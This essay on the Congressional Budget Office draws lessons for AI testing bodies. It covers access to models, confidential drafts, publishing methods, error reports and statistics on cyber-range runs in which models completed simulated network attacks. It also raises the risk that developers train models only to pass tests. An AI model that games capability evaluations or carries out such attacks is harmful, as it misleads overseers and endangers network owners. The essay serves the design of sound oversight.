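A body that only measures may find that nobody acts on its measurements. The CBO's history is encouraging at first sight. The office makes no policy recommendations, yet Joyce (2024) judged that it had become more influential than even its most optimistic founders had imagined.

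But that influence depends on whether Congress has to use the numbers. Bill Gradison, a former Republican congressman, said at the Brookings event that he and his colleagues had to work with the CBO's figures whether or not they thought them right, because Congress would use them for scoring. Congress doesn't have to act on the CBO's debt warnings, and debt more than tripled as a share of the economy over the two decades in which the office kept issuing them. Joyce observes that the office has less influence on overall fiscal policy when Congress isn't interested in reducing deficits. Stronger language might have helped, but he was doubtful, and lawmakers can ignore advice as easily as projections.

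A recommendation from CAISSI would probably have changed nothing in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, because the decision-makers were not relying on the office.

The better remedy could be for Congress to require the commerce secretary to respond in writing within, say, 14 days whenever a model crosses a published limit, and to give reasons for any decision not to act. The testers would report the result, such as 14 out of 40, and an elected government would be responsible for deciding what to do about it.

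In one remaining hard case, testers discover a danger a few days before release and nobody has set a limit for it. They should not have to wait for officials to set one. The law should let them immediately warn the company, the secretary and the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. The warning should state what the model did, how reliably it did it and whether the version about to go on sale can do the same. The recipients would understand what the testers feared, and the testers could still defend every statement in the warning as a finding.

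## Getting information from those with a stake in the result

Testers can warn about a dangerous model before its release only if the developer lets them examine it. CBO analysts have a similar problem, because many of the facts they need come from departments that run the programmes under review and from lawmakers who want their bills to pass. The law entitles CBO to much of the departments' data, but its analysts sometimes wait years for it.

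### The right to agency data

The Budget Act required executive agencies to give the CBO any material its director judged necessary, unless disclosing it would break the law. Other statutes give the CBO access to particular records, such as tax information for long-term models of Social Security and Medicare.

Analysts often start by asking the career staff who run a programme, because they usually have a good idea of how their department would carry out a new bill, which a dataset rarely shows. CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) acknowledged that an agency's response depends partly on relationships between its analysts and CBO's. Delays were also more common when a request concerned a policy the agency opposed. An agency can therefore delay an estimate without refusing a request, and as Richard Foster's case showed, a political superior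 can stop career staff from answering at all.

Sensitive records usually require a written agreement, and in 2021 the CBO had more than 20. Each took CBO staff 5 to 60 hours of work, but the wait for a final agreement ranged from less than a month to five years. The agreements typically name the analysts who may see the data and set rules for publishing results. Some also limit the topics analysts may study. A testing body should refuse such limits, because a developer could use them to keep testers away from a model's weak points.

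The exception for unlawful disclosure gave agencies grounds to refuse CBO's requests for data. For a 2023 report on Medicaid payments to psychiatric institutions, CBO analysts asked for data identifying the facilities. The agency refused, citing the exception and a 2000 change to public health law, according to *The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act* (2024), a fact sheet from House Budget Committee Democrats in favour of changing the rule. The analysts had to rely partly on less detailed public information and could not examine spending at those facilities.

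The *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024), which President Biden signed on 30 September 2024, removed the exception. Agencies must now supply what the director needs "with or without written agreement", as long as the CBO keeps the material as confidential as the agency must. A later law can narrow this right of access only by referring to it specifically. A companion law, signed two days later, lets agencies give the CBO a person's records without that person's written consent (Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act"* (2024)).

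The new right to agency data is limited. In *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, Biden (2024) said he understood the Act to leave room for the usual bargaining between Congress and the executive over sensitive information, and that agencies could still negotiate written agreements. The Act also sets no penalty for an agency that refuses.

The Act did not stop the CBO from losing data on student aid. For years the Education Department had supplied the incomes of people who received student loans and Pell grants, which help poorer students. In summer 2024 the department began getting some of this information directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That made it tax information, which the CBO had no authority to see, so the office could lose access without anyone deciding to obstruct it. In March 2026, almost 18 months after Biden signed the Act,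 Swagel was still asking Congress to amend the tax code. He warned that the loss would significantly reduce the office's ability to analyse those programmes from that spring.

The IRS also holds the figures needed to check one of the CBO's estimates. The CBO had expected a 2022 law's extra money for tax enforcement to raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Andrew Clyde, a Republican congressman, complained that the government had collected only $1.3 billion. The CBO replied in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that his figure covered only certain initiatives and that the IRS had not released the information needed to estimate the total. The IRS had also spent the money differently from the plans it gave the CBO in 2021.

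### Information from companies

The closest parallel to an AI developer may be a drug company. Before Congress created the Medicare drug benefit in 2003, companies told the CBO which drugs they were developing and where they expected cheaper generic versions to replace existing ones. The office signed nondisclosure agreements to get this information. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who was the CBO's director at the time, said in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget* that what the companies shared had informed the estimates "enormously".

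He welcomed information that arrived months before a vote. If someone complained about an estimate just before the vote, he assumed they were lobbying and started from the view that they were wrong. That was sensible, but a company can slant its figures just as easily months before a vote, and nondisclosure agreements prevent outsiders from checking them. Swagel has since issued public requests for information, which make it easier for a company's competitors and critics to contribute too.

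AI testers have an advantage here, because they can run the model instead of taking the company's word for what it does.

### Confidential drafts and preliminary figures

In the rural clinics example, committee staff learned privately what their first draft would cost. The Congressional Budget Office keeps such preliminary figures confidential until the proposal's sponsors make it public, so the sponsors can drop a bad idea without having to defend it. These figures get less internal review than published estimates.

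A proposal counts as public once a member has introduced it as a bill, a committee has voted on it or its sponsors have discussed it publicly in some detail. The CBO publishes every formal estimate of a public proposal. It delivers the estimate first to the sponsor, the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees and the Budget Committees, and posts it online soon after. If there is no time for a formal estimate of a public proposal, any interested office in Congress can ask for the CBO's analysis.

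Lawmakers also can't suppress a report by withdrawing their request once the work is substantially complete, because the CBO publishes it anyway. A testing body could adopt almost the same rule for companies that withdraw when a test goes badly.

Joyce argues that analysts must use consistent assumptions for every proposal in a policy area so that lawmakers can compare them. Holtz-Eakin explained that the Congressional Budget Office therefore freezes its baseline after analysing the president's budget, even if the economy then changes. Otherwise one health bill might look more expensive than another only because analysts had scored it after a bad jobs report. The office rarely makes exceptions, but it replaced the baseline in 2020 after the pandemic destroyed about 20 million jobs in a month. AI testers should likewise give competing models the same tasks, tools and amount of computing power.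 If they improve a test, they should run it again on the older models before comparing scores.

Access to CBO's analysts is less equal, and individual members get preliminary feedback only when time allows. For many years, CBO sent detailed reports on appropriation bills mainly to committee staff and to congressional staff who asked for them. In January 2026 it said it would begin posting these reports soon after the bills became law, which is too late to inform votes on them.

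### Whether sponsors can shape the result

The main argument for private exchanges is that they let sponsors change a bill. When the clinic bill's sponsors tightened the definition of "rural", the bill became cheaper because it paid fewer clinics. But a sponsor who can try a dozen drafts will also learn which provisions the analysts find hard to price, and may use that knowledge to write a bill that merely scores well. Opponents never see the rejected drafts. An analyst who has helped a committee for weeks may also hesitate to surprise it with a much worse final estimate.

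The published estimate is the main safeguard. It gets the fuller review and includes an explanation of its basis, and the other party's staff can question the analysts about it. The bill's final text is also public, so critics can see what the sponsors are proposing.

This defence is weaker for AI models. If a developer gets private results on ten versions and releases an eleventh, outsiders can't tell whether the developer made the model safer or only trained it to pass the test. Testers should still tell developers privately about vulnerabilities, but keep some test tasks secret. They should also state in their reports how many earlier versions they tested and what feedback they gave.

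### The breach of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the CBO confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems. The Washington Post had reported that officials suspected a foreign actor. Axios' *Congressional Budget Office investigating hack of its systems* (2025) noted that the intruders might have seen lawmakers' discussions of pending bills with CBO researchers. The network also held private exchanges about national security legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025).

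Swagel told the House Budget Committee on 18 November that the hackers had accessed some of the office's email and that his staff had seen no further sign of them. He would give more detail only in private. The Record's *CBO director testifies that hackers have been expelled from email systems* (2025) reported that members of Congress had allegedly been wary of communicating with the office in the week after the attack. If that wariness had lasted, committees might have stopped sending drafts to the CBO, and it would have lost much of its early influence on bills.

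The breach was also expensive. Congress gave the CBO $2.75 million more than it had originally requested for cybersecurity in 2026, and the office expected to spend over $7.1 million on it, nearly a tenth of its budget. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of government data, wanted an independent review of the CBO's security. It also asked Congress, in *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident*, to consider whether the office needed more safeguards before expanding its access to sensitive data. That is a fair concern, because hackers could steal more if the office had access to more data.

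An AI testing body would be a more attractive target for thieves than the CBO, because anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Testers can reduce this danger by leaving the weights on the developer's computers and testing the model remotely. But the developer could then see the test questions, so its agreement with the testing body should prohibit it from recording them or training on them.

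### What developers have to allow

CAISI has no equivalent of the CBO's right to agency data. In August 2024, under its original name, the office announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement specified no minimum testing period and no consequence if a company declined. President Trump's June 2026 order sets a 30-day maximum but no minimum. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access.

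California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to let government testers examine a model. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the Act provides for fines if the developer refuses. But the Commission can demand access only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, so Article 92 doesn't give it a routine right to test every model before release.

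A testing body that relies on agreements should insist on these terms:

- The company identifies the exact version it supplies and reports any later changes. If it continues training the model after the tests, the testers can repeat some of them on the version that customers will get.
- The testers receive the model both with and without its safeguards. If they had only the safeguarded version, a score of 2 networks out of 40 could mean that the model is bad at breaking in or merely that it usually refused to try.
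- Testing lasts at least 30 days, counted from the day the testers' access works. If the company releases the model sooner, the report states how many days they had.
- The company sees a draft for five working days and may correct factual errors, such as a wrong version number or a badly configured tool. It may also point out details that would help an attacker. If it disagrees with the conclusions, it can write a reply for the testers to publish beside the report.
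- The testers report every refusal, delay or restriction to Congress and mention it in the published result.

The 30 days and the five days are starting points, and a small model may need less time. Companies will probably object most to supplying a model without safeguards, because a leaked copy could do serious damage.

Congress could require testers to report refusals without regulating any company. The Data Sharing Act is a weak model because it required only one report, due within a year, which covered requests made under written agreements and went only to the chairs of the two Budget Committees. The CBO did better in its report on the Iran war, where it told every reader which figures the Defense Department had not supplied. A testing body could publish a similar notice when a company refused to supply the version of its model without safeguards. Customers and competitors would see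 it, though a company that expected a terrible result might still prefer the notice to being tested.

### The clearinghouse proposal

A bill's sponsor cannot choose which CBO analyst scores it, but AI developers usually choose the private firms that evaluate their models. A firm that wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit these firms and assign them to audits. Companies would pay for the system through an opt-in fee, and the government would oversee the auditors directly.

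Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the memo, compare this with company accounts, which outside auditors must check under the supervision of an independent board. They prefer supervised private auditors to an independent agency, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions, including the one in the *Slaughter* dismissal case, have made agencies less independent. The same decisions could also give the president control of the clearinghouse's leaders, who could then assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

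The memo claims that AI safety assessments rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select. This overlooks the tests by CAISI and UK AISI, though those also need the companies' consent. The clearinghouse would still remove a conflict of interest, because an auditor's next contract would no longer depend on the company it was judging.

The proposal's weak point is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer that feared an independent audit could stay out and keep hiring its own evaluators. Congress could discourage this by buying AI services only from companies that take part. Even then, an assigned auditor could do little with a restricted version of the model, so participation should also require companies to accept the access terms above.

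## Publishing methods, uncertainty and errors

Testers with full access to a model still have to convince people who never saw the test, and CBO analysts have the same problem with every cost estimate. The Budget Act requires the director to explain the basis for each estimate, and the office now publishes much more than that, including a yearly account of its own mistakes.

### Inside one estimate

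The Railway Safety Act of 2023, a Senate bill, would have created a fund to repay communities for emergency work after trucks or trains spilled hazardous materials. CBO (2025) later explained in a primer on uncertainty how its analysts had estimated the fund's cost.

A published estimate summarises the bill's main provisions and gives their cost year by year, generally over five years for spending that needs an annual appropriation and ten for other spending. *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*, from the taxpayers' advocacy group NTU, lists the remaining parts. The most useful is the basis of estimate, which gives the data sources and main uncertainties. Analysts also report any costs the bill would impose on states or businesses, and compare the bill with related versions from the same Congress.

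The baseline for the railway fund was zero because the fund did not exist under current law, so all its spending would count as an effect of the bill. Analysts estimated that spending from Transportation Department records of past spills. They expected about 80 spills a year from 2024 to 2033, at an average of about $230,000 each.

Multiplying those two numbers gives $18.4 million a year. The actual cost to the government would also depend on how soon the fund started paying and how much the companies responsible for the spills contributed. But a critic who thinks 80 spills is too low can substitute 100 and see that the total rises to $23 million.

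Baselines are harder to estimate when a programme already exists. A 2024 farm bill would have limited future increases in food benefits for poor households. The savings depended on how much the Agriculture Department's reviews due in 2027 and 2032 would have raised those benefits without the bill. The previous review and inflation had together raised the cost of the food basket used to set the benefits by about 23 percent. If the next two reviews raised benefits by less than CBO analysts expected, the bill would save less than they estimated, even if they had understood the bill perfectly.

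People's choices add more uncertainty. A 2020 veterans' bill would have given members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay towards an education benefit. Analysts had little evidence, so they assumed that 75 percent would pay. In 2012, after the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, the CBO estimated what share of the affected population lived in states likely to expand fully, partly or not at all. It made no predictions for individual states, so it also did not have to name the governors it expected to refuse.

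The primer describes a disagreement over a 2019 bill on tribal justice. The Indian Health Service thought the bill could require it to give prisoners significantly more care. CBO analysts thought the bill only settled which clinic had to treat a prisoner from another area, and estimated no significant cost. The primer notes that the estimate would have been higher under the service's reading.

Cost estimates end with the names of the people who prepared and reviewed them. The primer also names its two authors, 14 current colleagues who commented, an editor and a fact-checker. It acknowledges one outside reviewer, Charles Manski of Northwestern University, an economist known for arguing that the CBO's single-figure estimates convey more certainty than the agency has.

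Readers can see from the names whom to question, but *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report by the advocacy group OpenTheBooks, complains that the CBO does not release a list of its employees with their titles and salaries. The CBO is outside the executive branch, so the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, does not apply to it.

### Methods, models and outside advisers

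The CBO's December 2008 guide to health reform explained how the office would treat limits on insurance premiums, changes in medical practice and people's choice of plans. It also covered how the budget should treat payments that the law would force people to make to insurers. Publishing the guide before the 2009 bills existed made it harder for anyone to claim later that the office had picked a method to sink a particular bill, though critics still attacked its health estimates. The office did something similar in 2025, with a short report on the issues it might face if the government gave up control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies.

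The office's annual transparency report lists 11 kinds of activity. During 2025, the office released 51 data files and answered 37 written questions from members of Congress after hearings, according to the April edition (CBO, 2026). It had 25 collections of computer code on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, including the code for 10 newly released models on subjects such as tariffs, Social Security's trust funds and repair delays on navy ships.

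CBO posted all ten models within eight days in February 2026, after pressure from critics. It had posted only six in the previous five years, according to *A Good Start*, in the newsletter libertylensecon. At a House hearing in November 2025, Swagel had attributed the slow pace to scoring that year's large tax and spending law, and promised more in 2026. The critics welcomed the new code but wanted more.

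Publishing a model takes staff time that could go to estimates, and the transparency report acknowledges the need to balance the two. Publishing may also fail to win over critics, since Joyce suspects that some people who demand transparency from the CBO really object to its results. That's plausible, but an office can't tell in advance which critics are sincere, and the sincere ones sometimes find errors.

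Two panels of outside advisers, one on economics and one on health, see some of the work earlier. According to the agenda for the economic panel's autumn 2025 meetings (CBO, 2025), a CBO economist had 15 minutes to present the office's preliminary forecast, followed by 15 minutes for Seth Carpenter of the investment bank Morgan Stanley. An academic from Imperial College London discussed the office's method for forecasting productivity. Advisers can therefore raise objections before the forecast is final.

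The CBO used its economic panel to guard against charges of bias, as the panel's 1990 membership shows. The 18 members included Charles Schultze, who had been President Carter's chief economic adviser, and Martin Feldstein and Murray Weidenbaum, who had both held that job under President Reagan. The panel also included the research director of the country's main union federation, the fiscal policy director of a conservative think tank, and two former CBO directors. A forecast that such a group had scrutinized was hard to dismiss as the work of one party, though the panel only advised and the CBO's staff made the final judgment.

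### How wrong the forecasts are

Every year the CBO compares its budget projections with what happened. The latest comparison, CBO (2026), covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The last column gives the average size of errors in past projections made about as far ahead as the June 2024 projection.

| | Projection of June 2024 | Projection of January 2025 | Average past error |
|---|---|---|---|
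| Revenue | $334 billion too low (6 percent) | $203 billion too low (4 percent) | 6 percent |
| Spending | $121 billion too low (2 percent) | $102 billion too low (1 percent) | 3 percent |
| Deficit | $214 billion too high (0.7 percent of GDP) | $101 billion too high (0.3 percent of GDP) | 1.1 percent of GDP |

About half of the January revenue error came from tariffs. The CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, based on the tariffs in force on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. His administration then raised tariffs, and the duties came to $195 billion. Under a long-standing agreement with the Budget Committees, the CBO could not include a tariff increase until the administration had taken clear, official action. It still counted the whole difference as its own error, because it has always counted such changes that way, and separately showed what the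 errors would be without customs duties.

This is a good convention for a testing body to copy. If the body removed every error it could blame on someone else, its record would soon show no errors, and people wouldn't believe it.

Opponents do use these admissions against the CBO. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cited the average revenue error of 6 percent and put it at about $400 billion a year. Six percent of the revenue collected in 2025 is closer to $310 billion. The article also argued that the CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, which discourages tax cuts. The 6 percent figure can't show that, because it measures the size of errors and ignores their direction. The article's better evidence is that corporate tax receipts had exceeded the CBO's one-year forecast in five of the previous six years. That may point to a real bias, though six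 years is a short period and corporate taxes are hard to predict, with an average error of 18 percent.

It is fairer to compare the CBO's forecasts with those of other forecasters than to expect perfect accuracy. A separate report compares its economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and private economists. The July 2025 edition, CBO (2025), uses two private benchmarks: the Blue Chip consensus, which averages about 50 forecasts, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), an earlier edition, measured both the average error and the average absolute error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average error, so it can reveal a bias but not the size of the misses, which the average absolute error shows. These reports have generally found the CBO about as accurate as the other forecasters, partly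 because most forecasters miss the same recessions.

Recent administration forecasts have been much further from the private consensus than the CBO's. In September 2025, Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* showed the administration expecting much faster growth in later years than either the CBO or the private survey. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* compares actual growth with a projection by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. The council projected growth of roughly 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, but the economy grew by about 2.5 percent in fiscal 2025 and 2.2 percent in fiscal 2026. The committee warns that a miss doesn't prove the projection was bad, since later laws and events also affect growth. For the same reason, an accurate CBO forecast doesn't prove that the forecast was well made.

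### The Medicare drug benefit

These reports measure the accuracy of the CBO's projections for the whole budget, so they provide little information about the accuracy of any one cost estimate. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, analysts adjust it for laws passed after it was made, using the cost estimates from when Congress passed them. An error in one of those estimates therefore adds to the total error, but nobody can separate it from the other reasons that revenue or spending differed from the projection.

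Joyce names the Medicare drug benefit as one of the rare scores that outsiders can check, because it created new spending. But the $395 billion score covered the entire 2003 law, which also changed what Medicare paid private health plans and saved money in other programmes. Nobody can say exactly what those plans and programmes would have cost without the law, so a fair check compares the CBO's projection for the drug benefit alone with what the government spent on it.

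In a 2014 report, the CBO acknowledged that the benefit had cost roughly half as much in 2013 as the office had projected when the law passed. Growth in drug spending had slowed nationwide as patents on popular drugs expired and patients switched to generics, and fewer people had enrolled than expected.

The administration's higher estimate for the drug benefit turned out to be less accurate than the CBO's. In 2013 about three-quarters of people on Medicare had enrolled in the benefit, while the CBO had assumed 87 percent and the administration 94 percent. But the administration was much closer on private Medicare plans. It had assumed that 32 percent would enroll and the CBO 9 percent, and by 2013 more than a quarter had joined one. Readers can see that each side was closer on one assumption only because the assumptions were published.

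The overestimate also did harm. To keep the bill under $400 billion, its drafters left a gap in coverage in which many patients had to pay the full price of their drugs. If the CBO's estimate had been lower, Congress might have made the gap smaller. People who worry that the CBO underestimates costs tend to overlook the harm a high estimate can do.

### One figure or a range

The CBO produces specific dollar amounts, although an estimate that can miss by half seems to call for a range. Keith Hall, then the CBO's director, testified to the House Budget Committee that the budget process depends on specific amounts, as summarised by CBO (2018). Joyce agrees that budget enforcement needs one number.

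Critics reply that a single figure encourages false confidence. The newsletter libertylensecon, in *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, calculated that taxpayers' plausible responses to the 2025 tax and spending law could alone bring in about $438 billion more between 2025 and 2030. It expected most forecasts of the law's effects, perhaps all, to be far off. The exact figure is debatable, but a score that hides so much uncertainty can mislead members of Congress who read only the first page.

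These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The CBO already shows a range for its baseline. Demiroglu and Russek (2005), two of its economists, described how the office used past errors to draw a chart in which the likely range for the deficit widens with each future year. For individual bills, the CBO mostly describes the uncertainty in words. Joyce wants it to indicate the likely size of the error more systematically, while keeping one official figure for enforcement. He concedes that partisans might still quote the ends of the range. They could not, however, use those figures to raise a point of order.

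The CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, so a bill scored at exactly its $20 billion limit has roughly an even chance of costing more. Congress accepts this because an overrun and an underrun of the same size do similar harm. Underestimating a model's danger is usually worse than overestimating it, so a safety rule could use the top of the testers' range as its single figure. More testing usually narrows the range, which would give a company a reason to allow more runs if its model is really below the limit. A company whose model is above the limit would have a reason to stop early, so the rule should also set a minimum number of runs.

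### What testers can publish and what they should withhold

CAISSI has published none of its own assessments since June 2026, so outsiders can't judge its methods. The table separates the information its testers need to keep secret from the information they could publish.

| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | What the test measures, the number of runs, the time and tools allowed, and the scoring rule | Live test questions, until the testers retire them |
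| Elicitation | Hours of staff work, computing budget, and whether safeguards were on | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards |
| Result | Successes, total runs and the interval around the rate | Working steps of an attack or a weapon design |
| Company | The exact version tested and any limits on access | Model weights, training methods and product plans |
| Corrections | What changed, when and why, with the old figure still visible | Only details that would be hazardous in any report |

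Testers should fix the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance, along with the elicitation effort. Otherwise they could run a test ten times, dislike the result and run it ten more times without readers of the final report knowing. If the protocol contains secrets, testers can publish a cryptographic hash of it before testing. This is a short string of characters computed from the document, and changing even one word produces a different string. An inspector who is later allowed to read the protocol could check it against the hash to confirm that the testers had not altered it.

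A panel of advisers could examine whatever the public can't see. Its members would need security clearance and, like the CBO's advisers, would have to disclose their financial interests. The CBO panel's 1990 membership suggests choosing people who disagree with each other, such as a former company researcher, a critic of the industry and a statistician with no stake in AI. The panel should see the protocol before testing begins, while the testers can still change it. After testing, it could state publicly whether the withheld details support the published result.

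Old test questions are the closest thing testers have to the CBO's computer code. When developers have probably trained on a set of questions, the set is of little use for testing, so testers can release the harmless questions along with the scoring program. Outside researchers could then find questions whose official answers are wrong, or correct work that the program marks as failed. To correct such an error, testers would have to rescore every model they had compared, including any that had benefited from it.

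A testing body should also publish a yearly report on its errors. It could count a miss whenever its testers looked for a dangerous ability and didn't find it, but someone else demonstrated it within a year of the model's release. Following the CBO's treatment of tariffs, it should count the miss even if the outsiders used a tool that did not exist at the time of the test, and then explain how much the tool mattered. False alarms are harder to count, because the company may have prevented the danger by acting on the warning.

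### Three completions in ten, or six

The most common mistake in reading test results is to conclude too much from a small number of runs. In 2026 UK AISI tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must attack in many steps. One model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, and another in 6 of 10. A headline writer could easily report that the second model was twice as good at hacking, but 10 runs each are too few to establish that.

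The ten runs are a sample of what a model would do over many attempts. An exact 95 percent interval gives the underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with that sample. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7 to 65 percent. A true rate below that range would produce 3 or more successes less than 2.5 percent of the time, and a rate above it would produce 3 or fewer less than 2.5 percent of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 percent.

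The two intervals overlap from 26 to 65 percent. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two models differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two models were equally capable and completed 9 of their 20 runs between them, chance would split those nine at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37 percent of the time. The results are consistent with the second model being better, but they would also be unsurprising if it weren't.

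So the headline is wrong, and so is one saying that the models are equally good. An accurate headline would say that both models completed the attack, and the story could add that ten runs each were too few to rank them. The claim that both completed it needs no interval, since a model that has completed an attack three times can do it. This may be the more important finding for a government deciding whether defenders should prepare.

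A model that fails all 10 of its runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 percent. A model with that success rate would be very useful to a criminal who can try 20 times.

More runs would narrow the intervals. If the models had completed 30 and 60 runs out of 100, the intervals would be about 21 to 40 percent and 50 to 70 percent, and the second model would clearly be better at this task. But that would take ten times as many runs, and a long attack on a simulated network is expensive to repeat. If the purpose is to rank models, testers with little money may do better to run 100 attempts on one important task than 10 on each of ten tasks.

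The interval covers only chance variation between runs, and it assumes that the runs are independent. It doesn't account for the effort testers put into elicitation or for any difference between the simulated network and a real one. If the testers had spent a week improving their prompts for one model and an afternoon on the other, even 100 runs each would give a misleading comparison. The report should therefore put the hours of preparation next to the interval, so that a journalist skimming it will see both.

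## Public attacks on the CBO and who defended it

People attack results that hurt them, even when the methods are clear and the uncertainty ranges are honest. Presidents of both parties have called the CBO's figures wrong, biased or invented, usually when an estimate threatened a proposal they supported. The table lists six of these disputes.

| Dispute | CBO's estimate | Rival estimate | The director afterwards |
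|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's energy plan, 1977 | Oil imports lower by 3.6 million barrels a day in 1985 | Lower by 4.5 million (administration) | Rivlin got a second term in 1979 |
| Reagan's budget, 1981 | Deficit of about $50 billion in 1984 | No deficit in 1984 (administration) | Rivlin finished her term and stayed until a successor arrived |
| Clinton's health plan, 1994 | Deficits up by roughly $70 billion by 2000 | Down by nearly $60 billion (administration) | Reischauer finished his term; a Republican Congress replaced him in 1995 |
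| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Deficits down by $143 billion over ten years | Up by $562 billion (a former CBO director) | Elmendorf got a full term in 2011 but not another in 2015 |
| House health bill, 2017 | 23 million more people uninsured after ten years | About 13 million more (Medicare's actuary) | Hall stayed until 2019, past the end of his term |
| House tax and spending bill, 2025 | Deficits up by $2.4 trillion over ten years | Down by $1.4 trillion (White House) | Swagel plans to retire when his term ends in January 2027 |

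None of these directors lost their job mid-term, and several of their defenders disliked the estimate in question.

### Carter's energy plan

Alice Rivlin, the CBO's director, told a House committee in 1977 that President Carter's plan to cut oil imports would save a fifth less oil than he claimed (Rivlin, 1977, *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin*). Carter was a Democrat, and Democrats controlled Congress and had chosen Rivlin to run the CBO.

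About two-thirds of the gap concerned coal. The administration expected 44 percent of potential new industrial users to burn coal instead of oil or gas, while CBO analysts expected 33 percent because of transport problems, environmental concerns and the difficulty of scheduling new plants. The rest came from tax credits, mainly one for home insulation. Analysts expected 24 million households to reinsulate by 1985, but thought that about 16 million of them would do it without the credit because fuel had become so expensive. Even the CBO's lower total was generous to Carter, because it included 1.3 million barrels a day from measures that the analysts had not examined and assumed would work.

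Rivlin was less restrained with reporters. *The Congressional Budget Office*, Cahill's review of Joyce's book, recounts a briefing at which she said there had been much talk of sacrifice but that "one does not see this" in the plan, a comment closer to a judgment than an estimate. Two years earlier she had accused President Ford's administration of overestimating spending to justify cuts, so she had now publicly contradicted a president from each party. She later credited Muskie and Bellmon, the senators who had backed her on hiring, with helping her resist political pressure.

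Other forecasters also doubted Carter's plan. Resources' *Energy Policy Stalemate in an Eventful Year* reported that those inside and outside the government generally thought oil imports could reach double his 1985 target, even if Congress passed the whole plan. Congress passed a weaker version in 1978, and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger expected it to save 2.5 to 3 million barrels a day. Imports did fall by 1985, but only after oil prices had more than doubled, so the drop doesn't show whose estimate was better.

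The same year, the CBO estimated that Carter's welfare plan would cost $17 billion, more than triple the White House figure. The Los Angeles Times article *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994) claimed that the estimate alone killed the plan. Joyce doubts that the CBO's estimates have that much power over a president's proposals.

### Reagan's budget

In March 1981 the CBO reported that the new administration had badly underestimated the cost of its first budget. President Reagan called the figures "phony", then withdrew the word and said the two sides had used different assumptions. His budget director, David Stockman, took the unusual step of inviting reporters into his office to criticize the CBO, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan hits budget-figure charge* (1981). Stockman complained that the report ignored how drastically Reagan was changing policy,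 which was a reasonable objection because a forecast based on how people behaved under old policies can miss the effects of a sharp change.

Some people in the administration wanted to get rid of Rivlin. Joyce said at the Brookings event that Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, told them she was doing a good job and that this was no way to treat the CBO.

Domenici was just as protective when Rivlin got too friendly with the White House. That autumn Stockman suggested to Rivlin that they compare economic assumptions before the next budget, to avoid another public fight. She went to his office with the chief economists of both Budget Committees. When she returned, Domenici and the Senate committee's senior Democrat, Ernest Hollings, were furious. Rivlin told the Miller Center interviewers that the two senators treated her "like a naughty child". They accepted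 that she had only exchanged information, but said they could not explain the meeting to their colleagues.

The CBO's 1981 deficit forecast was closer than the administration's, but still far too low. After Congress passed Reagan's tax cut, the CBO expected a deficit of about $65 billion in 1982, falling to about $50 billion in 1984. The administration had planned to balance the budget by 1984. A recession followed, and the 1982 deficit was $110.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service (1985) put the 1983 deficit at $195.4 billion. Rivlin admitted in the interview that both sides had been "way wrong", though people remembered only that she had predicted the larger deficit.

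Muris (2004), who had worked in Reagan's budget office, argued that it was unfair to judge the administration's forecast with hindsight, and instead compared it with other forecasts from the same time. His argument has some merit. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in the mid-1990s, a senator recalled that in 1980 and 1981 the CBO, the White House and most private economists had all expected a surplus of $150 billion to $200 billion by 1985. Reagan's forecasters were more optimistic than others, but many others were also far too optimistic.

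Rivlin's successor, Rudolph Penner, also contradicted Reagan, though he had served in a Republican administration. In February 1985 he told senators that Reagan's latest plan would leave deficits at around $186 billion a year for the rest of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The White House had promised $82 billion by 1990. Congress did not adopt the plan in full, and the 1990 deficit was about $221 billion.

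### Clinton's health plan

Early in 1993, President Clinton told Congress that he would rely on the CBO's figures for his economic plan, and Republicans laughed. The Los Angeles Times' *Honest Numbers?* explained that many of them thought the office was biased because Democrats controlled Congress. Clinton answered that the CBO had usually been more cautious than past presidents and closer to the truth.

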